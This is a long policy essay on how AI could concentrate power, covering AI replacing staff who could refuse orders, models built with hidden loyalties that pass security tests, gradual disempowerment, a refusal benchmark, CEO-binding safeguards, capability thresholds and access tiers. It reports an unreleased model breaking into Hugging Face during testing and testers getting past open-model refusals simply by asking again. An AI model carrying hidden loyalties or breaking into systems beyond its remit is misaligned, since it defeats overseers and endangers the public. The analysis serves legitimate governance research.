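#### Replacing people who could refuse

Military and government leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them. This would remove a check that exists even in dictatorships. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces can refuse particular orders and, if the government antagonizes them too much, overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Stead and Hobbs add that leaders have always depended on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might organize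 a challenge.

A leader might be able to seize power without automating a whole army. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene. A small automated force could do the same if everyone else hesitated.

No country is close to doing without soldiers, and targeting systems like Maven speed up the work of military staff more than they replace them. AI is closer to replacing office workers, as the shrinking of the Chinese religious affairs unit showed, so officials may lose their power to refuse orders well before soldiers do.

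Training government AI systems to obey the law instead of a particular person is a remedy that works only if no single person controls their retraining. Every copy of such a system would refuse an illegal order, which no one can expect of every soldier. But whoever can retrain the system can remove all those refusals at once, while a leader facing reluctant soldiers has to persuade or replace them one by one.

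#### Building in hidden loyalties

The leaders of an AI project could build systems that seem to work normally but secretly serve them. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A foreign government or a faction within the state could try the same by tampering with a system during development. According to 80,000 Hours, a secretly loyal system might also pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps build, some of which might end up in the army or the civil service.

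This route would suit someone with no army, because the state would buy the disloyal system and put it in place. It is also the hardest of the three to assess. The loyalty would have to survive testing and later rounds of training, and the engineers would have to miss it or keep quiet. The route becomes more plausible if AI does most of the engineering, since fewer people would see the work, or if one company is so far ahead that nobody outside has tools good enough to inspect its models.

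Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers helps only if the military doesn't trust any one of them with enough force to win alone. It also gives a foreign spy agency more companies to infiltrate.

#### Keeping the strongest models to a few people

Senior people in an AI project or a government could have sole access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They could use these systems to build power until a coup became possible, or to hack a rival's military AI and turn it against the rival. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them, and the cryptography findings show that a few organizations can hold a capability that everyone else lacks.

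How dangerous this is depends on the size of the lead. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a company six months ahead has a model that can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rivals' models can. That is useful, but probably not enough to overpower a state. If AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, a six-month lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. Most of the worry about exclusive access therefore depends on research speeding up like this and on rivals being unable to catch up quickly. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such a speedup might never happen or might not last long.

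### When nobody seizes anything

Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. On their account, economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. States need taxpayers, workers and recruits, which has given them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people's income from labor and the bargaining power that came with it could both shrink.

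Competition would drive the change. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions might lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals. Each step could be legal and popular. Kulveit and colleagues expect that public services might improve at first, with less crime and petty corruption.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for resources like land and energy, or because the state no longer has a reason to look after them.

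| | Coup using AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone plan it? | Yes, a small group | Not necessarily |
| Is it legal? | The seizure isn't, though the preparations may be | Each step can be |
| What makes it possible? | Plotters no longer need willing helpers | Institutions no longer need people's work, taxes or service |
| Who gains? | The plotters | Institutions that adopt AI first, and perhaps no human in the end |
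| What might prevent it? | Audits, shared access and staff who can refuse | Human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and agreements between countries |

The fourth row makes it hard to label gradual disempowerment as enhancement of an incumbent, because an institution may grow stronger without strengthening the person who nominally runs it. For example, a finance ministry might become far more capable while its minister understood less and less of what it did and mostly approved what the AI recommended.

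People often distinguish power grabs from gradual disempowerment by speed, but *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* suggests that intention matters more. A group of politicians could spend ten years deliberately turning a democracy into a dictatorship. Companies competing for attention might release extremely persuasive AI within a few months, before people had any defense against it, and disempower much of the public without meaning to. An analyst who looks only for sudden events or only for deliberate plots would miss one of these cases.

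#### How strong is the case?

The best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them as examples of governments that need their people less and answer to them less. Norway does not fit this argument well. In a comment on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a reader points out that Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. Norway is only one country, and oil never came close to supplying all of its income, but its history suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxpayers, at least while it still needs their labor.

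The argument also assumes that nothing interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims concentrated power could lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. For instance, while their votes still count, voters who lose their jobs might elect a government that restricts AI.

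Kulveit and colleagues explain why correction could fail. People would use one system to correct another, but the systems can weaken together. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state protects people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This makes correction harder, but it doesn't show that correction would fail everywhere. A single large country that kept its people influential would be an example to others, though Kulveit and colleagues fear that it would fall behind economically. They also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

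### Who counts as an incumbent

A head of state is the clearest example of someone who already holds power, and would gain from AI mainly by replacing people who might refuse orders. AI could also help a leader stay in office. In the past, rulers have died, lost the support of their generals or fallen to stronger rivals. Stead and Hobbs call the weakening of such limits *structural entrenchment*. They count a concentration of power as extreme only if it severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

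The heads of AI companies already hold power in the AI industry, but not in the state. They have no soldiers or officials to replace with AI, so hidden loyalties and exclusive access would matter more to them. They could also enter government openly. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an AI company wins three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. Its executives become strong enough to seize the council but don't need to, because the advisers already steer each decision in their favor.

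AI companies and government officials can also check each other, which complicates the choice of remedy. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so. Weaker oversight would have the opposite effects. An analyst who recommends either should say who would check whichever side gains power. For example, oversight by a legislature, a court and an independent auditor adds less to a president's power than oversight by an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

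### How two people can both be right about concentration

One person may say that a handful of companies control AI, and another that control is spread among an enormous number of users. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, shows how both can be right, by separating three things that people call concentration:

- *Development* is concentrated if a few organizations build most of the best models.
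- *Service provision* is concentrated if a few companies own and run the computers through which everyone reaches those models.
- *Control* is concentrated if a few people decide what the AI systems actually do.

In 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that service provision was too, but thought control was still widely spread. More recent figures mostly concern development and provision. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

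*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measured concentration at every layer on the same index and found that it rises toward the raw inputs. At that end of the chain, the incumbent may be a country that refines nearly all of some material and can use export licenses to exert its power.

An objection to Barnett's scheme is that the three kinds depend on one another. If a few companies own the computers, they can cut users off whenever they like, so the users' control isn't real. Barnett replies that Amazon could in theory take back the servers it rents out, but it needs the revenue, and contracts and laws restrain it. If a company could seize control of all the AI it hosts without losing much, then observers had been wrong about who was in control.

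This reply preserves the definitions but is less reassuring about the future. If power means getting your way when others resist, then it belongs to whoever would win a dispute between the company and its users. The need for revenue restrains a company only while customers pay more for its computers than it could gain by using them itself. A company whose AI could do highly profitable research might prefer to keep its computers for that work. Users' control is therefore good evidence about who directs AI today, but much weaker evidence about who would direct it in a crisis.

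### Does preventing spread require concentration?

Some people accept that concentrated power is dangerous but think that wide access to the strongest AI would be worse. They expect advanced AI to create something like Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, in which ordinary people can build nuclear weapons, and they doubt that a defense would exist for every weapon AI could help people design. They therefore argue that a few governments or companies must keep the strongest AI to themselves and have enough power to stop anyone else from building it.

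80,000 Hours lists two further benefits. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and if one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other.

The argument is strongest for a capability that is cheap to use, can kill on a huge scale and has no good defense. It is a weaker case for giving a small group control of AI in general, because a company can block help with making viruses while letting everyone use the same model for law, medicine and politics. The argument also holds only if the small group stays in control as training costs fall, and the monitoring that Toner described would then need more power every year.

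80,000 Hours replies that other measures, such as regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards, could reduce the same risks. It also warns that the contest to create a monopoly could start the war that the monopoly was supposed to prevent, even though the monopoly might be peaceful once it existed. If governments believe that the winner will hold power permanently, each has more reason to cut corners or attack a rival that seems about to win.

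It may also be possible to limit how many strong models exist without giving one person control of them. Suppose a government has a single very capable system, and dangerous uses need approval from the executive, the legislature and a court. If each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1 percent. If one party controls all three, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Shared control would also slow down legitimate emergency uses. Rules that let only chosen users have a strong model also raise the question of who has control, on a smaller scale, since somebody has to choose the users.

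### What to measure instead of uplift

An analyst can replace the usual question, how much AI improves an actor's performance, with three others.

| Question | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the strongest model? | The number of people with unrestricted access, and how many months they have it before outsiders do | A few people have a long lead |
| Who can refuse? | The number of people whose cooperation a decision still needs, and what happens to those who say no | One person can give an order and have AI carry it out |
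| Who can see what is done? | Who can read the records of AI use, and whether the user can alter them | The only people who can read the records work for the user |

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* divides the checks on power into formal ones such as laws and elections, hard ones such as rival wealth and military force, and soft ones such as access to information. It argues that losing one makes the others easier to remove. For instance, an official who could refuse an order has little reason to do so if nobody has explained its purpose.

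#### Who can use it

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes a simple way to measure concentration, as the size of the smallest group whose combined share of control reaches a chosen level. A smaller group means greater concentration. For two-thirds of AI computing capacity, that group is at most three companies. But the measure doesn't show how control is divided within the group. Three chief executives might control the three companies, or hundreds of people might all have to agree. An analyst should therefore repeat the count for the people within each company.

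#### Who can refuse

Soldiers, officials, engineers and suppliers can refuse to help those in power. As AI takes over their work, the AI model itself may be the only thing left that can refuse. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models would do so, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Each model received 576 English requests for help with changing who holds power, along with 192 control requests that shifted no power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

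Models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent in which somebody else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6 percent in which the user would take power from somebody else. When the user wanted to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent if the target was one person to 41.3 percent if it was a whole society.

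The requests also varied in the user's existing position, from newcomer to established to dominant. Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect of position within any single type of request, but when they combined the three types, models were somewhat more likely to refuse users who already had more power. This is weak evidence that models hinder incumbents, and the effect is too small to rely on.

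A low refusal rate isn't necessarily bad, because the requests named no illegal or violent methods, and a person who wants to win an election or a colleague's job is also trying to take power from somebody. The differences between models are more worrying. Average refusal of the requests that shifted power ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent, so a user whom one model refuses can often go to another. Martorell and colleagues tested single messages with the models' reasoning switched off, which may not match how a model behaves over weeks of work for a government. A head of state or an AI company executive might also have a version of the model without the public version's refusals. Measuring whether AI can refuse such people would require testing the versions they use.

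#### Who can see

Records of how an organization uses its strongest models matter because courts and journalists can't object to what they don't know about. An analyst can ask who keeps these logs, who outside the chain of command can read them, and whether staff can report a concern without losing their jobs.

Measuring gradual disempowerment requires broader indicators. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Laws were becoming more complex long before AI, so this measure would need a baseline from earlier decades. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these indicators would be dangerous, and Kulveit and colleagues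 list finding such tipping points as an open research question.

### Safeguards that bind the chief executive

Most of the safeguards that AI companies describe protect against outside users and thieves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, also recommends that safeguards bind employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

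Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get significant help from its AI in causing a catastrophe. This recommendation applies once AI can fully replace a company's research staff at a competitive cost, or once AI research has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Meeting it would probably require rules for internal use of AI, and monitoring and access limits that prevent anyone from bypassing the rules. The developer would also have to account for insiders modifying a model, including at least some attempts to build in a hidden loyalty.

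This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for the same stage is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behavior by insiders. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. It would help others see what is done, provided that someone other than the chief executive controls the logs and the AI that reads them.

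The policy's current checks on the CEO are mixed. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on the company's risk reports and the resulting plans for developing and releasing models. They must then share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' AI poses similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

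At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and they can report violations of the policy anonymously. If a violation report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive, though the board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible violations.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that little in the policy is likely to bind Anthropic in any important way, because the company can change it at any time. On this reading, the policy rests on trust. The criticism is particularly serious for safeguards against the company's own leaders, since the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. However, the board must approve those changes, and Anthropic has to publish them by the day they take effect.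 Mowshowitz also says that the points at which the board and the trust can block big advances are among the most important commitments.

The recommendation would be stronger if someone the chief executive can't fire could read the logs and stop misuse. Even then, it would restrain only people inside AI companies. Restraining a president who obtained the same model for the government would require separate limits, which no company can impose on a state that can take the model by law or by force.

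## How to write capability thresholds for each group

Anthropic's recommendation about insiders applies only once AI can replace a company's research staff or has greatly sped up AI research. A condition like this is a *capability threshold*, a stated level of model ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. A usable threshold names four things:

1. the actor the model helps
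2. the baseline, or what that actor could do without the model
3. the harm, by kind and size
4. how large a change counts as crossing the threshold

Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model "significantly helps novices make viruses". AI models from 2025 raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol almost fivefold, but similar models had no detectable effect on novices' success in a real laboratory. A company could cite the first result to argue that its model had crossed the threshold, or the second to argue that it hadn't.

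The choice of baseline matters most when models improve in small steps. Suppose 1 percent of science graduates could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raises this share by 3 points, to 16 percent. If the threshold is a gain of 10 points over the previous model, no model crosses it, but if the gain is measured from 2021, the fourth model does. A fixed baseline is therefore better for a threshold. It is a worse guide to whether withholding one model would help, because attackers may already have another that is nearly as good, so developers should assess that separately.

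### What the current texts name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with them. Critical covers abilities that create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards for these even during development. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

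Jackson and colleagues compared companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, including Amazon's and those in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of that framework to introduce version 3.1, which adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risks that signatories must assess. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it covers both significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could have, which is very close to the distinction between enablement and enhancement. California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. Under both texts, developers set the exact thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI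 (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and SB 53.

| Threshold or legal definition | Actor | Baseline | Harm | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Significantly help" |
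| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help that enables the novice |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or a known one if the model works alone | Enables the expert, or completes the whole process |
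| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Not stated | Not stated | Attacks on well-protected systems | Needs no human help |
| Google DeepMind, cyber, version 3.0 | Not stated | Not stated | "Severe scale" | "Sufficient uplift" |
| Amazon, cyber | Someone with undergraduate-level hacking knowledge | Other public research and tools | Finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | "Material uplift" |
| EU code, CBRN weapons | Malicious actors | Not stated | Attacks or accidents | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact |
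| California's SB 53 | Not stated | Information available from sources other than AI models | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a weapon, or a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |

Most of these texts are vaguest about the size of the change. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. Even a word like "material" can be quantified. Gupta and colleagues did this by setting a minimum gain before Amazon's trial of attack plans. A number can still be arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

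The texts also differ on how much harm counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients and cost $5 billion would be catastrophic under the Californian definition but well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and addresses the Californian definition in separate documents.

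### The gap between novices and experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sums up the company's two biological levels as covering a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a novel one. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds make much the same division. Neither company has a threshold for a trained biologist who lacks one specialty and wants to make a known virus.

Modest help may raise a mid-tier actor's chance of success far more than a novice's, as in the worked example of the success curve. In that case, a company that tested only for help to novices would find almost no effect, even though mid-tier actors had become much more dangerous.

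The gap matters less for companies that already apply their safeguards against novices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because filters that block dangerous virology questions can also stop a trained biologist. It matters more for a developer that is waiting to build safeguards until a model reaches its first threshold.

### From state programs to scarce specialists

Anthropic has changed its second weapons threshold considerably. The original, added in March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

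Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then design, test, formulate and spread a new agent without having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example).

The policy no longer specifies who employs the team, and instead describes the bottleneck that AI would remove. The table shows which gains alone would be enough to cross each version of the threshold.

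| What AI makes possible | 2025 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized state designs a new pathogen without a top specialist | Yes | Yes |
| A rich cult does the same | No, because it isn't a state | Yes |
| A mid-sized state produces a known agent twice as fast | Probably | No |
| A major power with its own specialists tests far more designs | Only if a smaller state would also gain | No |
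| A biologist with a doctorate makes a known virus | No | No |

The new wording better fits groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and educated members but lacked the right expert. It is also easier to test, because a company can ask specialists whether a model does what they do. But the test still relies on a few people's judgment, an objection raised in the outside review of Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

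The new wording is worse at covering how AI could strengthen the most capable existing actors. A program like the Soviet one already had leading specialists, so a model that could replace them would add little. It could gain more from cheap labor and faster testing, which the old wording covered at least for smaller states. Because the model must support the whole process, a company might also argue that one with excellent designs but poor advice on spreading an agent is below the threshold, even though a state could manage the spreading itself.

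Crossing the threshold would also change Anthropic's conduct less than its recommendations for the industry suggest. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably get around, and much stronger protection against theft. But Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on them.

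### Astra and the threshold with no actor

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

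A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition depends on who is using the model. To test Astra, OpenAI had experts supervise it for safety but barred them from giving it ideas or directing its research. According to the system card, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also broke through an operating system's protections within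 12 hours.

The outside testing company Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system may not amount to "many" well-protected systems. The framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened", so the rating is partly a judgment.

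OpenAI had begun tightening its controls in August, before it settled the question. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, and developers can write it into a policy. Anthropic (2024), for example, promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

#### What the wording gains

Leaving the actor out of a threshold makes sense when an AI agent can do the whole job, since the user's skill then hardly matters. It also makes testing faster, because the company doesn't have to recruit novices and a control group.

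The wording also covers harm that no user intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A threshold that mentioned only the help a model gives to malicious people would not have covered this breach.

#### What it loses

A test that bans human guidance can underestimate what a skilled team would gain. OpenAI notes that most AI-assisted research on software flaws involves a person who suggests ideas and steers the AI away from dead ends. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each one. It would complete the whole attack alone about 35 percent of the time. If an expert could correct half of its failures, it would succeed about 60 percent of the time. A state agency has such experts,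 so it could benefit from a model well before the model reaches the Critical level.

OpenAI's High level covers some of this, because it includes models that remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. But it doesn't specify an actor either, so you can't tell from either level whether a model has mostly enabled amateurs or strengthened spy agencies. The two groups call for different safeguards. Refusing suspicious requests may stop many amateurs, but a state might steal the model or compromise a trusted customer's account.

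OpenAI had to consider specific actors again when it designed Astra's safeguards. The system card covers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations in three scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at an international financial system. For each, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort required. A threshold that names no actor can therefore serve as a warning, if developers then analyze who would benefit.

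The wording may soon change. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The September system card still used the 2025 wording.

### Are novices just easier to test?

Both companies' first weapons threshold concerns people with little training. A cynical explanation is that the companies chose this group because novices are easier to study than experts or states.

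OpenAI's framework partly supports this charge. It fully tracks a risk only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure the relevant abilities. A risk that is serious but hard to measure can at most become a "research category", which has no High or Critical level. Nuclear and radiological weapons are one such category.

The developers give a different reason. Anthropic argued in 2024 that helping people with basic technical backgrounds could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. Righetti's model supports this for people acting alone, but it excludes states and large groups, so it can't justify paying less attention to them.

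Anthropic's 2024 policy also treated states' gains as small before anyone had measured them. It did not require the next level of security to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company, on the grounds that further testing "should confirm" that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. Researchers still have no good way to run such a test.

Companies also write thresholds for actors more capable than novices. OpenAI has had an expert threshold since at least April 2025, and Anthropic added its state-program threshold even though it was almost impossible to test. For cyberattacks, Amazon describes a moderately skilled actor, while OpenAI doesn't specify an actor. The charge is therefore too strong for the frameworks as a whole, but it is more convincing about what they leave out, especially states that use AI to make known weapons faster or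 more cheaply.

Companies also often test a novice threshold without any novices, because it is more convenient to test what a model knows than what people can do with it. For Astra, OpenAI used four sets of laboratory questions and compared the model's scores with experts' scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the cutoff was 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert who outperforms 80 percent of the others, and Astra scored 56 percent. With scores adjusted for refusals, Astra passed three of the four cutoffs, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy. It treats Astra as High for biology as a precaution and acknowledges that laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

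### Power without a threshold

OpenAI's tracked categories cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its research categories cover AI systems acting on their own or undermining safeguards, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons. None of these categories covers a government or company using AI to control other people.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the first version of the framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it didn't meet the new criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing.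 The need for a wider response from society doesn't excuse the developer from measuring persuasion. The EU code still lists large-scale manipulation among the risks its signatories must assess.

| Risk | Nearest existing text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software replaces officials or soldiers who could refuse orders | None | Any measure of how many people an order still needs |
| An agency watches a whole population | None | A limit on scale, or a requirement for outside approval |
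| A few people have a far stronger model than everyone else | Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for automated research | Any measure of the lead or of who has access |
| A model is secretly loyal to one person | Anthropic's recommendation on insiders | A trigger before AI research is automated |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest, because it mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It is also unusually exact. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed makes it 81 times as effective, because two years' progress happens in one. But the threshold measures how fast AI improves, not who controls the result. A president could replace thousands of officials with today's models without AI research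 speeding up.

The gap exists partly because power depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic already accounts for use in its threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their developers. That threshold applies when people rely heavily on such systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one workplace but not in another. Developers and lawmakers could write a similar *usage threshold* for concentrated power.

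The next table gives a sample threshold for each group. The numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Actor | Baseline | Harm | Change that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Science graduates with no laboratory experience | Tools of 2021 | A known virus that could kill over 10,000 people | Success on harmless stand-in tasks rises by 10 percentage points |
| Mid-tier actors | Biologists with doctorates in another specialty | Tools of 2021 | The same virus | Success on the same tasks rises by 10 percentage points |
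| Incumbents seeking weapons | A team of 20 researchers with $10 million | AI models of 2023 | A new agent worse than COVID-19 | Working designs per year double in a harmless stand-in project |
| Incumbents seeking control | A government agency | Its staffing in 2023 | Watching a million people without court approval | The agency needs only a tenth of the staff |

A company could test the first three thresholds before releasing a model, though testing the third would be slow and expensive. It could apply the last threshold only to customers whose use it can see, which would exclude a service like Mali's that runs everything on its own machines. A legislature or court would have to enforce the last threshold, and existing law provides little basis for this. SB 53, for instance, excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

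## How to decide who gets access

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide who may use it and for what. The choices range from letting anyone download it to letting only a government run it.

| Option | Newcomers it stops | Incumbents it strengthens | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Only those without the hardware or basic skill to run it | States and gangs that can retrain it and run many private copies, though small defenders gain too | For good, because nobody can recall the copies |
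| General release with filters | Most who ask directly, fewer who keep looking for a way around | The developer, which decides what everyone may ask | Until an open model can do the same |
| Verified tiers | Anonymous users, and people with no plausible job in the field | Security companies and established professionals | Until an open model can do the same |
| Selected partners | Nearly all, unless a partner leaks | The companies chosen, often very large ones | Until an open model can do the same |
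| Government-only use | Nearly all | Spy agencies, armed forces and police | Until an open model or a rival state can do the same |

If the safeguards hold, all four restricted options delay newcomers about equally, until somebody releases an open-weight model with the same abilities. The choice among them mostly determines who can prepare in the meantime and who gains an advantage over everyone else. Some states won't have to wait, because they can build or steal a comparable model.

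### How long newcomers have to wait

Open models are now about half a year behind closed models at hacking. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was the best open model at hacking that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested. It did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

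Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one that hacks equally well would have been due between August and November. But AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reports that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

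Even a one-in-ten success rate gives an attacker who can try 20 times an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the chance is the same each time. AISI estimated that one long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and failed attempts on a real one might alert someone.

Open models also rarely refuse dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals by asking again.

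### OpenAI checks identities

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the person as well as the request (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). A request to find flaws in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and filters that stop the attacker also get in the owner's way. Users send a photograph of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

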